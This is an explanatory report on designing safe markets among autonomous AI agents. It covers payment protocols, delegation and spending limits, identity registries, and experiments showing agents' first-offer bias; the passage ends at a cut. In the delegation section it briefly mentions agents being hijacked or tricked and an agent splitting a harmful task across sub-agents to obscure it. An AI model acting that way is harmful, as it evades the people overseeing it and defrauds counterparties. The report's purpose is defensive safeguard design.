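# Institutions for safe markets among autonomous AI agents

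## What a market among AI agents is and what can go wrong in it

In a market among AI agents, software finds the other side of a trade, agrees the terms and pays. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions, such as placing an order, without a person approving each step. It acts for a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it trades. The counterparty, the other side of the trade, may be a person, a firm or another agent. Many of these markets also have an operator, who runs the marketplace and can admit, suspend or exclude agents.

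A principal gives a buying agent a goal, some limits and a means of payment. For instance, the principal might ask for a cleaned dataset of hotel prices by Friday for no more than $120. The agent searches for sellers, compares their offers, agrees terms, pays, and checks what arrives. A mandate is a signed record of what the principal has authorised, including the limits, but it cannot cover every case. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, a survey written for economists, Hadfield and Koh (2025) compare this problem to writing a complete contract, because nobody can state in advance a preference over every possible purchase. The agent will therefore sometimes buy something the principal would not have chosen. They expect this gap to matter more as instructions become more general, as with "go make $1 million".

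Agents trade in three settings with different risks. When an agent shops for a person, the seller is usually a merchant with a registered name, and a card network can often reverse the charge. When agents hire other agents, neither side may know who owns the other, and the work they sell is often digital and hard to inspect. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) imagine a robot that pays a second robot to take on a nearby task, while the second robot pays an online agent to help judge whether the price is fair. When agents trade financial assets, shares or tokens of the same kind are interchangeable, so quality is hardly in doubt, but a fall in the price affects every holder at once.

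### How much agents trade in late 2026

Shoppers use AI for advice far more often than they use it to buy. Manic's *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (2026) reports that more than half of shoppers used AI to choose on Black Friday 2026, while AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% over the year, but this figure counts visits, which may end with a person paying or with no purchase.

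Payment companies are building ahead of demand. Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production in October 2026 and expected that number to double within months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). Hobart-Williams reported in *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (2026) that transaction volume was still low and that purchases between businesses were the more promising part.

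Most of the available numbers on agents that hire other agents count registrations. On Agentverse, a platform from the company Fetch.ai, agents can list themselves in a directory, exchange messages, charge for services and pay one another. Dey and Viradecha (2026) report in *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* that the platform had more than 36,000 registered agents in early 2026. They also tested its programming interface and found that 29 of about 204 documented functions worked fully with an ordinary access key. More than 150 organisations support A2A, a protocol through which agents from different firms find one another and share tasks, but none of these figures measures how many trades take place.

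Payments leave a better record, at least where agents use x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web requests in stablecoins (tokens pegged to a currency, here the dollar). *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million payments on the blockchain Base. But such a count is easy to inflate, because the intermediary that relays an x402 payment also covers the blockchain fee, and the public record doesn't show who controls the sending and receiving accounts.

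In *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?*, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much of the activity was real. They collected 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base over 280 days to June 2026, worth $44.1 million in all, or about 32 cents each. Honest agents are automated too, so they couldn't treat automation as a sign of fakery. Instead, they checked whether the money reached anyone outside the payer's own cluster of linked wallets. In 21% of payments it provably did not, because a wallet paid itself or the funds moved in a closed loop. Another 64% stayed inside a cluster with a common source of funds or similar signs of linkage. Ling and colleagues do not call these payments fraudulent, because a company that holds wallets for its customers' agents would leave the same pattern. They estimate that independent trade was between $0.19 million, the amount that demonstrably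 reached a service they could name, and $20.3 million. Generating the same number of payments would have required about $356,000 in fees.

That leaves open how many of the payers were AI agents rather than ordinary scripts. *Who's Actually Paying?* (2026), by Noah Hodge of the blockchain analytics firm TRM Labs, starts from $52.7 million in x402 payments on three blockchains since May 2025. Hodge removed self-payments, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers, which left $25.6 million. Between 0.6% and 7.5% of this, or $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like the work of agents. He estimates that such payments now total $5,000 to $11,000 a month. He concedes that the test may be too strict, because it treats varied prices as a sign of an agent and would mistake an agent that repeatedly buys one service for a script.

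Other estimates use different definitions but are of the same order of magnitude. Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* gives an adjusted x402 volume of about $15.0 million since May 2025. In *The Web4 Agent Economy*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found $639,049 in payments on Base over 30 days, using data they collected in August 2026. The broadest total, from the firm Keyrock, is $73 million of agent transactions in a year. Fortune's *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (2026) compared that total with the $14.5 trillion that Visa processes annually, which is about 200,000 times as much.

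Financial trading by AI agents is harder to measure. Simple algorithms have traded shares in fractions of a second for years, but they are far cruder than agents built on language models. Jin and colleagues studied a small sample of blockchain agents, following 605 wallets linked to registered agents that advertise tools. Between January and August 2026, 445 of these wallets sent a total of 87,359 successful transactions, ranging from plain transfers to lending and exchange trades. Because there is so little genuine trade in all three settings, designers have few failures in live agent markets to learn from and have to reason from simpler cases.

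### A $100 order

A buyer's agent might order a cleaned dataset for $100. The dataset is worth $150 to the buyer, and honest work costs the seller $60. If both sides do their part, the buyer gains $50 and the seller $40, so the trade creates $90 of value. But one side may have to go first, and the other may then be able to walk away without consequence.

| Who performs first | Other side's gain if it performs | Other side's gain if it walks away | Loss to the side that went first |
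|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer pays $100 | Seller: $40 | Seller: $100 | $100 |
| Seller delivers the dataset | Buyer: $50 | Buyer: $150 | $60 |

Whoever moves second does better by breaking the agreement. A seller that has already been paid saves $60 by not doing the work, and a buyer that already has the dataset saves $100 by not paying. An agent that foresees this will refuse to go first, so no trade happens and the $90 gain is lost, although both sides wanted the deal.

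The trade could still happen if one side trusted the other enough to go first. A buyer who stands to lose $100 or gain $50 should pay first only if the chance that the seller delivers is at least two in three. A seller who stands to lose $60 or gain $40 should deliver first only if the chance of payment is at least 60%. A buyer or seller dealing with a stranger's software has little reason to believe the odds are that good.

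Cutting the order into ten slices of $10 reduces what each side can lose at once, but does not remove the problem. On the last slice, the side that performs second has no future trade to protect, so it keeps what it received and gives nothing in return. If the other side foresees this, it will not go first on that slice. The ninth slice then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier slice, back to the first. In practice, people often do complete such sequences, and slicing is a sensible precaution where the goods can be divided. It works less well for goods such as datasets, where nine-tenths of the data may be worth much less than nine-tenths of the price.

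### Hidden quality and cascading losses

Cheating of this sort is the simplest way for the order to fail. Escrow, in which a third party or a program holds the $100 until the parties have met agreed conditions, would make it unprofitable. But someone still has to judge the dataset's quality, and if buyers' agents cannot tell good data from bad, a market can collapse even when everyone pays.

The economist George Akerlof set out the argument in his 1970 paper "The Market for 'Lemons'", with used cars as the example. Sellers know whether their cars are bad ("lemons") and buyers do not, so buyers offer a price that reflects the average car. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw. The average car for sale is then worse, so buyers lower their offers and more owners withdraw.

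The same can happen to datasets. Suppose there are three kinds of seller in equal numbers. Thorough sellers spend $60 on work worth $150, hasty sellers spend $30 on work worth $60, and junk sellers spend nothing on files worth nothing. A buyer's agent that cannot distinguish them will pay at most the average value, $70, and at that price all three kinds will sell. If the number of junk sellers doubles, the average drops to $52.50, which does not cover the thorough sellers' costs, so they leave. The average then falls to $20, so the hasty sellers leave too. Only junk is left, and buyers stop buying, even though every deal with a thorough seller would have created $90 of value. The problem is in one respect worse for datasets than for cars, because a car's condition is largely fixed before the sale, while a capable seller of data can agree on a price and then decide to do the job badly.

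A market can also fail when many agents react in the same way at the same time. Ordinary mistakes tend to cancel out: one agent overpays, another underpays, and the average price stays about right. Hadfield and Koh point out that this depends on the mistakes being independent and not leaning to one side, and that copies of one agent, deployed across many firms, make correlated mistakes. A standard formula shows how much this matters. If each of *n* agents misjudges a value by a typical amount *s*, and the correlation between any two agents' errors is *r*, the typical error of their average is

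*s* × √(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*).

Suppose 10,000 buying agents each misjudge the dataset's value by about $30. If their errors are independent, their average estimate is off by about 30 cents. A correlation of only 0.1 between their errors raises that to about $9.50, and adding more agents hardly reduces it.

A shared error turns into a cascade when one party's reaction causes the next party's loss. Suppose the seller in the $100 order has promised $40 of its $60 cost to a second agent that labels the data, and is counting on the buyer's money to pay it. If hundreds of buyers run on the same model and it wrongly flags this type of dataset as contaminated, they all cancel within seconds. The sellers then cannot pay the labellers, and the labellers cannot pay for their computing. In financial markets, losses spread through the price. Agents sell because the price has fallen, and their selling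 lowers it further, as probably happened among trading algorithms in the "flash crash" of 2010. Cheating and bad quality mostly hurt the people who took part in the trade, but a cascade also reaches people who never dealt with the agents that started it, so careful contracts between buyers and sellers are not enough to prevent one.

### How agents differ from human traders

Human markets have all of these failures too, and people have developed safeguards to manage them. *Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) lists the main ways agents differ from people in markets, mostly as advantages. Agents respond in milliseconds, while people take minutes to days. An owner can copy an agent's code, knowledge and strategy exactly, and can create or shut down agents at once as demand changes, which the paper expects to make markets more elastic. These properties make a fair case for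 letting agents trade, but they also weaken several of the safeguards.

AI agents can transact too fast for a person to notice when something goes wrong. Tomašev and colleagues conclude that guardrails have to be in place beforehand, because real-time human oversight will often be impossible. Hodge points out that confirmation steps, holds and review queues for payments assume a human decision, and an x402 payment doesn't involve one. Agent payments are also too small to trigger most limits on value and so numerous that they trigger nearly every limit on count, so controls tuned to human customers are too loose in the first case and too strict in the second.

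Because agents can be created instantly, new identities are easy to get. A human trader who cheats usually has to go on living under the same name, but a party that runs agents can drop the name it cheated under and return with another. It can also operate many identities that pretend to be independent, which computer scientists call Sybil identities. In the $100 order, a seller that takes the money and does nothing saves $60. If new names are free and nobody can trace the owner, the threat of losing the old name deters this only when that name, including the future business attached to it, is worth more than $60. Easy access to new names also worsens the lemons problem, because one owner may be able to double the number of junk sellers in a few minutes.

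Shared models cause the correlated errors described above. Human traders also make correlated errors, because they follow fashions and copy one another, but to a lesser degree, since two people rarely make exactly the same misjudgement in the same second.

Finally, an agent has no assets or liberty of its own to lose. A court can take a human trader's savings and, in serious cases, imprison the trader. Software can't be imprisoned, and an agent can lose money only if someone has given it control of funds that a court or a program can seize. A penalty therefore has to fall on the agent's principal or on a stake, which is a deposit that the agent forfeits if it cheats.

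### The institutions that agents lack

Hadfield and Koh argue that well-functioning markets exist only where legal rules support them, whereas economic theory tends to treat a market as something that appears whenever people gain from trade. Property law determines what a seller can sell, contract law lets people rely on promises about the future, and agency law allows one person to deal through another. Corporate law creates the firms that do much of the trading. Public regulators add taxes, fines, licences and disclosure duties. Traders also keep records of past conduct and form clubs that can expel cheats. Merchants relied on such private arrangements well before the regulatory state existed. People built all of these institutions for themselves and their organisations.

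A market first needs a way to identify its participants. Hadfield and Koh show that identity seems natural but takes a lot of legal work to establish. The Qin dynasty imposed surnames so that it could tax and conscript its subjects. In ancient Athens, a man had to register as a citizen in his father's village unit before he could own land or take a contract to court. Today a firm must register with a state before it can sue or be sued there, which helps make others willing to contract with it. In December 2025, Hadfield and Koh found no equivalent for AI agents.

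Hadfield and Koh see two ways the law could assign responsibility for what agents do, and do not choose between them. It could require every agent that enters a contract to be registered to an identified person or firm that answers for its actions. But most legal systems are reluctant to hold people liable for acts they could neither foresee nor control, and agents' actions are hard to foresee. Alternatively, the law could treat agents somewhat like corporations, able to sue and be sued in their own name. This would work only if agents held assets that a court could take.

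A year later, the argument applies less to agents that work for a registered company, because they can rely on the company's name, bank account and access to courts. Even then, the link to the company can be hard to prove, and suing over $100 is not worth the cost. The argument applies most strongly to permissionless markets, which anyone may enter without an operator's approval or a verified legal identity. Registries have since grown in these markets. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 agent identities under ERC-8004, a public standard for listing agents on blockchains, but found only 16,892 buyers in their 30 days of payments on Base. Hodge notes that declaring who owns an agent is voluntary and that most participants do not do it. A counterparty can look up a registry entry without a declared owner, but cannot tell from it whom to hold responsible.

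### Emergent or intentional, permeable or sealed

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, offer two distinctions for deciding where to build institutions for agents and how closely to tie the resulting market to the rest of the economy. An agent economy is intentional if somebody designed it for a purpose such as safe experimentation, and emergent if it arose as a by-product of many people adopting agents. Separately, it is permeable if money and shocks pass easily between it and the human economy, and impermeable if they do not.

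They call every such economy a "sandbox economy", even one fully open to the outside economy. "Sandbox" usually has a narrower meaning, a market whose connections to the outside economy somebody restricts and monitors. They acknowledge that an economy that is both emergent and fully permeable is just agents taking part in the existing economy, and they think present trends lead there.

The x402 payments fit that description. Anyone can join, and Hodge found that 99.6% of the value moves in a single dollar stablecoin, so participants can lose real money. The market's small size limits the danger for now, but nobody designed it as a safeguard, and it could change quickly.

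A fraud or crash in a sealed market stays contained and can be studied with little harm, while the same event in a permeable market costs people money. But Tomašev and colleagues accept that a fully sealed market would be useless, because agents are meant to get things done outside it. They suggest intermediate designs, such as a separate currency for agents with controls on exchanging it for ordinary money, which would slow contagion without stopping trade.

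They also make the less obvious claim that no single actor controls how permeable the agent economy is. Its permeability depends on the choices of everyone who builds or uses agents, so reducing it is a collective action problem, and because coordination is difficult, an unplanned and open economy is more likely. A marketplace operator can still decide which assets agents may bring into its own market, how much they may take out and how fast. But it cannot stop the same agents from trading elsewhere under looser rules, or from carrying losses made there back into its market.

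## Establishing who stands behind an agent

A seller's agent that receives an order for a $100 dataset may want to know four things about the buyer's agent: which software it is, who its principal is, what it is authorized to do, and whether it is the same agent that bought a dataset last month. Each needs its own test, because an agent can pass one and fail another. A company's agent may prove whom it works for but have no authority to spend money, and an agent with a two-year record may have changed owners yesterday.

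| Question | Test | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which software is this? | The agent signs a fresh random number, and the counterparty checks the signature against the key in the agent's record | Which AI model is running |
| Who is its principal? | The counterparty checks that the principal signed a delegation to the agent's key, and that a trusted issuer has verified the principal | Whether the principal could pay damages |
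| What may it do? | A program compares the order with the agent's limits, expiry time, past spending and any revocation | Whether the principal would want this purchase |
| Is it the same agent as last month? | The counterparty compares the key, owner and model version with last month's | Changes that nobody recorded |

Most of these tests rely on digital signatures. An agent signs messages with a private key, a secret number that it holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that private key and that the message hasn't been altered since. The random number the agent signs must be new each time, or an eavesdropper could record one answer and send it again. An identifier without a key doesn't prove who an agent is, because any agent can copy it. IETF's *A2A-Auth* (2026), a draft internet standard, therefore requires credentials that bind an agent's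 identifier to a key or token under the agent's control.

A signature shows who controls a key, but not which model produced the order. *AICID* (2026) proposes a public record of the base model, version and human operator of each AI system that contributes to scientific papers, but readers would still have to trust whoever filled in the record.

It is also unclear what should count as one agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposes giving IDs to instances, such as a single chat session, as well as to models. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes an instance as a model set up for one user, with its own tools, memory and history. Thousands of principals may use the same model, so an operator that banned the model after one fraud would punish all of them. If it banned only the instance, the principal behind the fraud could start another in seconds, so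 an effective ban has to apply to that principal.

### Delegation from principal to agent to sub-agent

Agents often act for people by logging in as them. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation, which outside services cannot detect, and recommends delegation instead, in which the agent presents a token that names both the user and the agent. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) designed such a scheme on top of OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These protocols already let a calendar app read someone's flight bookings and let a person sign in to one website with an account from another. For the dataset order, the scheme would work as follows.

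1. The principal signs in to an identity provider, which issues an ID token, a signed statement of who the principal is.
2. The principal registers the agent with the provider. The agent receives an ID token of its own, which can also describe its capabilities and limitations.
3. The principal signs a delegation token. It contains a fingerprint (a short code computed from the data) of each ID token, the limits ("datasets, at most $100"), an expiry time such as Friday at 5 p.m., and an address where others can check for a revocation.
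4. The agent sends all three tokens with its order. The seller's agent checks the signatures and fingerprints, the expiry time and the revocation address, and then compares the order with the limits.

Suppose the buying agent wants a second agent to inspect samples before it commits. The buyer can sign a delegation to the inspector's key, for instance "samples, at most $30, until Thursday noon", and attach the principal's original delegation. Under IETF's *AAP for OAuth 2.0* (2026), also a draft, an agent that delegates passes on a subset of its own privileges. A seller that deals with the inspector should therefore check every delegation back to the principal and confirm that none is broader than the one before it. The inspector can spend no more than the smallest limit in the chain and must act by the earliest deadline.

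Enforcing a spending limit requires one running total for the whole tree of delegations, because checking each link separately can miss overspending. If the buying agent gives three sub-agents $60 each, every delegation is below the principal's $100 limit, but together the sub-agents can spend $180. *Provable Authority* (2026) proposes a protocol that reserves part of the total, in one indivisible step, before it issues a credential for a single purchase, so that two sub-agents cannot claim the same dollars.

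Chains also help investigators after something goes wrong. Chan and colleagues point out that an agent could split a harmful task into pieces and give each to a different sub-agent. An ID linking the sub-agents to the agent that created them would let an investigator connect the pieces. An ordinary OAuth token does not allow this because it is valid for only one service.

A seller needs only a clock to tell that an agent's authority has expired, but it has to ask whether that authority has been revoked. A seller that checks the revocation address only at noon will accept an order at 12:10 from an agent whose authority was revoked at 12:05. The seller must also check the whole chain, because if the principal revokes the buying agent's authority, a seller that looks only at the inspector's own delegation will miss it. IETF's *AAP* (2026), a separate draft despite the similar name, is meant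 to spread revocations within a fixed time across many cooperating authorities. An operator can use such a time limit to work out the possible loss. If revocation takes up to ten minutes and a hard limit, enforced outside the AI model, stops the agent from spending more than $1 a minute, a hijacked agent can spend at most $10 after its principal has tried to stop it.

### Writing and checking a $100 limit

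Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets sign-in standards, now hosts it. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes two kinds of mandate. The checkout mandate covers what the agent is buying and goes to the merchant. The payment mandate covers how much the agent may pay and from which account, and goes to the payment companies. Each has an open form, which sets limits before the agent has found anything to buy, and a closed form, which authorises one particular purchase.

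When the user will not be present for the purchase, the shopping agent first drafts the open mandates. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* then requires a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, to show the user the draft and get approval. The user has to read it carefully because the agent may have misunderstood the request. South and colleagues likewise recommend that a model turn plain language into formal rules and a person review them. They warn that people who see too many requests start approving them unread, but they also consider plain-language instructions too unreliable to be the only safeguard. A formal rule about which resources an agent can use still holds if somebody tricks the model.

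In the open payment mandate, the core of a $100 limit is one line:

```json
{"type": "payment.amount_range", "currency": "USD", "max": 10000}
```

The $100 maximum is written as 10000 because AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines this field as a whole number of cents. A developer who writes 100 authorises only one dollar, and a program that reads 10000 as dollars allows a hundred times too much. The mistake is easy to make because a short example on the same page gives the maximum as 100.50, which contradicts the definition. IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), a draft with a different format, gives an example cap of 50.0 without a currency in the rule. An operator should test orders at $99.99, $100.00 and $100.01 before admitting agents that use any of these formats.

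The rest of the open mandate can list the permitted sellers and payment methods, and it contains the agent's public key, so that a thief who copies the mandate cannot use it without the agent's private key. Suppose the agent now finds a dataset for $95. The merchant signs the checkout, and the agent signs closed mandates that contain the checkout's fingerprint, the payment mandate with an amount of 9500. Before the credential provider, the company that supplies the user's payment details, releases anything, it checks that:

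- the user, or an agent provider on its list of trusted firms, signed the open mandate;
- the key named in that mandate signed the closed one;
- the mandate is still valid and the seller is on the permitted list;
- the currency matches and 9500 is no more than 10000.

The merchant separately confirms that the fingerprint matches the checkout it signed. An offer at $105 would fail the amount check, and the provider would return an error. AP2 requires ordinary code, never a language model, to make all these checks. Both sides keep receipts, which can serve as evidence in a dispute.

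The line above caps each payment, not the total. If the agent may reuse the mandate, ten purchases of $100 would all pass. Capping the total requires AP2's separate budget rule, under which the provider adds each new amount to what the agent has already spent. If the agent has spent $60 of a $100 budget, a $45 order passes the cap on each payment but fails the budget rule, because the total would be $105. The budget rule's units are also unclear, because the page's example is 1000.00 and the definition does not say whether that means dollars or cents.

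Timing is harder to get right. If two $60 orders arrive at once and the provider checks both before recording either, the agent spends $120. AP2 forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it receives a rejection of the previous attempt. But AP2 also treats the agent as a potential attacker, so the companies that check mandates have to enforce this rule themselves. *Provable Authority* cites an extension to AP2 by Lan and colleagues that makes each authorisation usable only once, even when several requests arrive together.

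*Agent Governance Protocol*, from the banking standards group BIAN, criticises AP2 because a payment company cannot revoke an agent's authority while the agent is running, so a compromised agent continues until someone notices. The criticism uses the mandate names from AP2 version 0.1, which Google has since replaced. Version 0.2 recommends the shortest expiry time that still lets the agent finish its task, which limits the damage however well revocation works. Version 0.2 does not yet cover the inspector in the earlier example, because it leaves delegation from one shopping agent to another out of scope.

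### When an identity changes hands

Under AP2, an agent can pay only after a credential provider has checked its authority to use the means of payment. The blockchain standard ERC-8004 requires no such check. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how its identity registry works in practice. Anyone can register an agent and receive a numbered token of the type used to trade digital art. The token points to a registration file, stored elsewhere, that lists the agent's name, description and the web addresses where it offers services. The owner can replace the file at any time and can sell the token. When the token changes owners, the registry deletes the agent's payment address so that money doesn't go to the previous owner by mistake. The new owner must prove control of a wallet before listing it as the new payment address.

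Registration proves little about the agent itself. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* states that cryptography cannot guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless. Xiong and colleagues found that, on each of three blockchains, at most 15% of registered agents had both a valid file and a live service.

The agent's ratings belong to the token, so whoever buys the token gets them too. This isn't necessarily bad, since firms often sell their names. Hadfield and Koh ask whether agents should be able to trade their records, and economists have an argument for allowing it. Suppose an owner who plans to leave the market next week would gain $60 by cheating on a last $100 order. If the owner can sell the identity, and the fraud would lower its price by more than $60, the owner makes more money by filling the order honestly.

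The same sale can also enable fraud. A buyer who pays $500 for a trusted identity and then takes $100 from each of six customers before the bad ratings appear makes $100. Whether trade in identities helps therefore depends on how quickly customers learn of a sale. The blockchain records every transfer of an ERC-8004 token, so an operator can show customers the date of the last one. After a sale, the operator can also treat the agent as new or hold its payments for longer.

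But control can change without a transfer. Ethereum's *ERC-8217* lets an owner attach an ERC-8004 identity to another token. Whoever buys that token then controls the agent, but the ERC-8004 ownership record stays the same, so an operator has to check both records. The company RNWY offers a token that its holder cannot transfer, as proof that an identity has not been sold. This rules out an open sale, but an owner can still sell the private key or the company that holds the key. Buying a private key is risky because the seller may have kept a copy.

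The owner can also replace the model and keep everything else. The registration file gives a web address, and whatever software answers there is the agent. A seller could earn good ratings with a capable model and then switch to a cheaper one without changing the token or the file. A company that hosts models can also update them for all its customers, so the model may change without the seller choosing it. New instructions to the same model can change an agent's behavior just as much.

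To catch such changes, an independent party has to certify what software an agent is running, and the certificate has to lapse when that software changes. Chan and colleagues list claims a certificate might cover, such as which tools an agent can use and how closely people supervise it. They also cite the firm TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Sites with something to hide had the most to gain from its seal, and a 2009 study found that certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones.

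### Who should vouch for the principal

Three alternative designs link agents to their principals. The strictest is compulsory registration. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes admitting an agent to a market only if a central directory links its key to an owner with a verified legal identity. The same rule would apply to agents that other agents create. Hadfield and Koh discuss a similar requirement for any agent that enters a contract. In the second design, a payment network or platform does the checking for its own customers. For example, Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol authenticates agents to merchants. The third design, used in ERC-8004, is a permissionless identifier, meaning one that nobody has to approve.

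Compulsory registration has the strongest case on accountability. It lets a fraud victim find a person or firm to sue, although the law may not treat the agent's act as the owner's. It also makes it harder for one owner to pose as a thousand. Chan and colleagues mention someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming synthetic music from many fake accounts. But a directory is only as reliable as its checks, and a shell company with no assets can still register. Payment networks also identify their customers, and they can reverse a charge or cut off an agent within minutes. For a $100 order, that is more useful than the right to sue. A permissionless identifier gives the victim a public history but may leave nobody to hold responsible.

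Registration also needs an authority that can refuse entry. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes markets where several organisations have agreed on common rules from open environments with no central authority. In open environments, compulsory registration would need a law, and agents could still trade wherever that law does not apply.

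Privacy is the main objection to registration. Chan and colleagues warn that even the threat of losing anonymity can expose people to harassment and deter whistleblowers, and that thieves can break into identity systems. A payment network may hold less information about a person's legal status than a state register, but it has data on what the person's agents buy. Permissionless identifiers carry no name, but they are less private than they look because the payments are public and permanent. A single mistake that links a wallet to a person exposes the wallet's whole history.

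Each design also shuts some people out. Someone without official papers or a registered company may be unable to register, and a card network may be unable to identify someone without a bank account. This exclusion is the best argument for permissionless identifiers. CryptoSlate reported that Ethereum's official account promised AI services could "interoperate without gatekeepers". Such identifiers let a new seller in a poor country join on the same terms as a large firm, but they also let a cheat rejoin the day after being expelled.

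Gatekeepers may also misuse their position. AP2 lets the companies that check mandates accept a signature from an agent provider on a trusted list instead of the user's signature. Whoever maintains the list can keep a rival's agents out of the market, and a firm that sells its own shopping agent would have a motive to do so. FIDO's stewardship makes the protocol more neutral but does not determine who goes on each list. A state directory concentrates the same power in a government. An operator that relies on a trusted list or a state directory should publish its reasons for refusing an agent and offer an appeal.

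### Proving one fact and hiding the rest

Much of the conflict between privacy and accountability comes from showing a whole document to prove one fact on it. Selective disclosure avoids this. An issuer combines each fact about the principal with its own random number, computes a fingerprint of each pair, and signs the list of fingerprints. To prove one fact, such as that the principal is a registered company in the EU, the agent reveals only that fact and its random number. The seller recomputes the fingerprint and looks for it in the signed list. The random numbers prevent the seller from guessing the hidden facts by testing likely values.

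AP2 uses this method for its mandates. If the open payment mandate lists five permitted sellers, the credential provider needs to see only the one the agent chose. AP2 also keeps the spending limit from most merchants, because the payment mandate goes to payment companies. This protection is weaker when a merchant processes its own payments, which AP2 permits. In the scheme of South and colleagues, the seller checks the limit itself, and a seller that knows the buyer can pay $100 has little reason to offer $80.

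Even with selective disclosure, two sellers who see the same signed list from an agent can match the signatures and tell that they share a customer. To avoid this, the agent can use a fresh credential for each trade, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the credential behind it. Revocation can also leak information, because a seller that asks the issuer whether a credential is still valid reveals where the agent is trading. South and colleagues note that credentials of this kind can reduce central logging, but that the established sign-in protocols have better-tested support for revocation. They expect hybrids to be the practical choice.

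A seller that knows only that a real company is behind an agent still can't sue that company. Chan and colleagues suggest that a trusted intermediary could hold the principal's name and release it when needed, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. They don't specify who could request the name or on what grounds. A market could settle this in its entry rules, for instance by requiring release after a ruling against the agent. It could also let principals choose among several intermediaries so that no single one controls access to the market.

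A market should demand more proof of who stands behind an agent when the other side has more to lose. When an agent pays 32 cents in advance for a web request, the seller does not need to know the agent's principal. The buyer risks only 32 cents, but a seller that cheats 100,000 such buyers makes $32,000. Markets should therefore base identification thresholds on a principal's total receipts rather than the size of each payment. To do that without publishing names, the intermediary can give each principal one pseudonym per market and link all of that principal's agents to it.

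## Setting the rules for search, bargaining and pricing

Once a buyer's agent knows who the sellers are, it has to find a good offer and agree on a price. The operator influences both by deciding which sellers appear in a search, when their offers arrive, what text the buyer's agent reads and which prices the sellers can see. Microsoft published an experiment on these questions with simulated customers in October 2025, and Anthropic ran one that December with its employees' own belongings.

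### Microsoft's simulated marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a market in which assistant agents bought for customers and service agents sold for businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two features, such as outdoor seating. An assistant could search for businesses, message them, receive priced offers and pay. Searches returned only names and descriptions, so the assistant had to ask businesses about their features and prices.

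They measured consumer welfare, the total value that customers received minus what they paid. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. If the items cost $10 on average, a customer who got everything for $9 gained $11, while one who paid $9 for a meal at a restaurant without the required seating lost $9. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and three smaller open models.

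When the search returned the three best matches to each assistant, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible welfare. Welfare fell when assistants had to write their own queries and page through the results, but the proprietary models still did better than a simple rule of buying from the cheapest business with the right menu.

Raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced welfare by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 (set to minimal reasoning) and by 65.4% with Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many the search returned. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them but did no better. Bansal and colleagues suspect that an assistant with a long list starts more conversations with unsuitable businesses, receives poor offers early and accepts one of them.

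Every model that managed to trade strongly favoured the first offer it received, so a business in such a market gains more from responding faster than from improving its product. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace*, a shorter account of the experiment, reports that GPT-4o chose the first offer 100% of the time, Sonnet 4.5 93.3% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 86.7%. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of answering first at 10 to 30 times, though it was smaller for GPT-4.1, which chose the first contractor 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

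All these models are more than a year old, and newer ones may be more patient. The software is open source, so an operator can repeat the experiment with current models as one of its admission tests.

### Collecting and shuffling offers

An operator can remove the reward for speed by collecting offers for a fixed time and passing them on together. Suppose three sellers offer equally good datasets for $90, $100 and $110, and each is equally likely to answer first. An agent that takes the first offer pays $100 on average, while one that compares all three pays $90. Bansal and colleagues measured agents' bias toward the first offer but tested no remedy, so the evidence for this rule is indirect.

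Waiting for offers delays the purchase. A minute hardly matters for a dataset due on Friday, but it is far too long for a 32-cent web request, so the waiting time should depend on the type of good. Offers should also stay sealed until the time is up. Otherwise, sellers will wait until the last second to see what the others have bid.

Offers that arrive together must be listed in some order, and that order can affect which one an agent chooses. *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) gave 28 models 3,600 choices among New York hotel rooms and repeated each choice with the options swapped. Five models took the first-listed room in 88% to 100% of cases. All five were small by current standards, with no more than eight billion parameters. The choices of the other 23, including GPT-5.4, depended on the rooms themselves. In Microsoft's market, GPT-4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also showed almost no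 preference for a place in the search results. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports a stronger position bias in people than in most models. Position bias is therefore mainly a problem with small, cheap models, but a principal is likely to use such models for small purchases.

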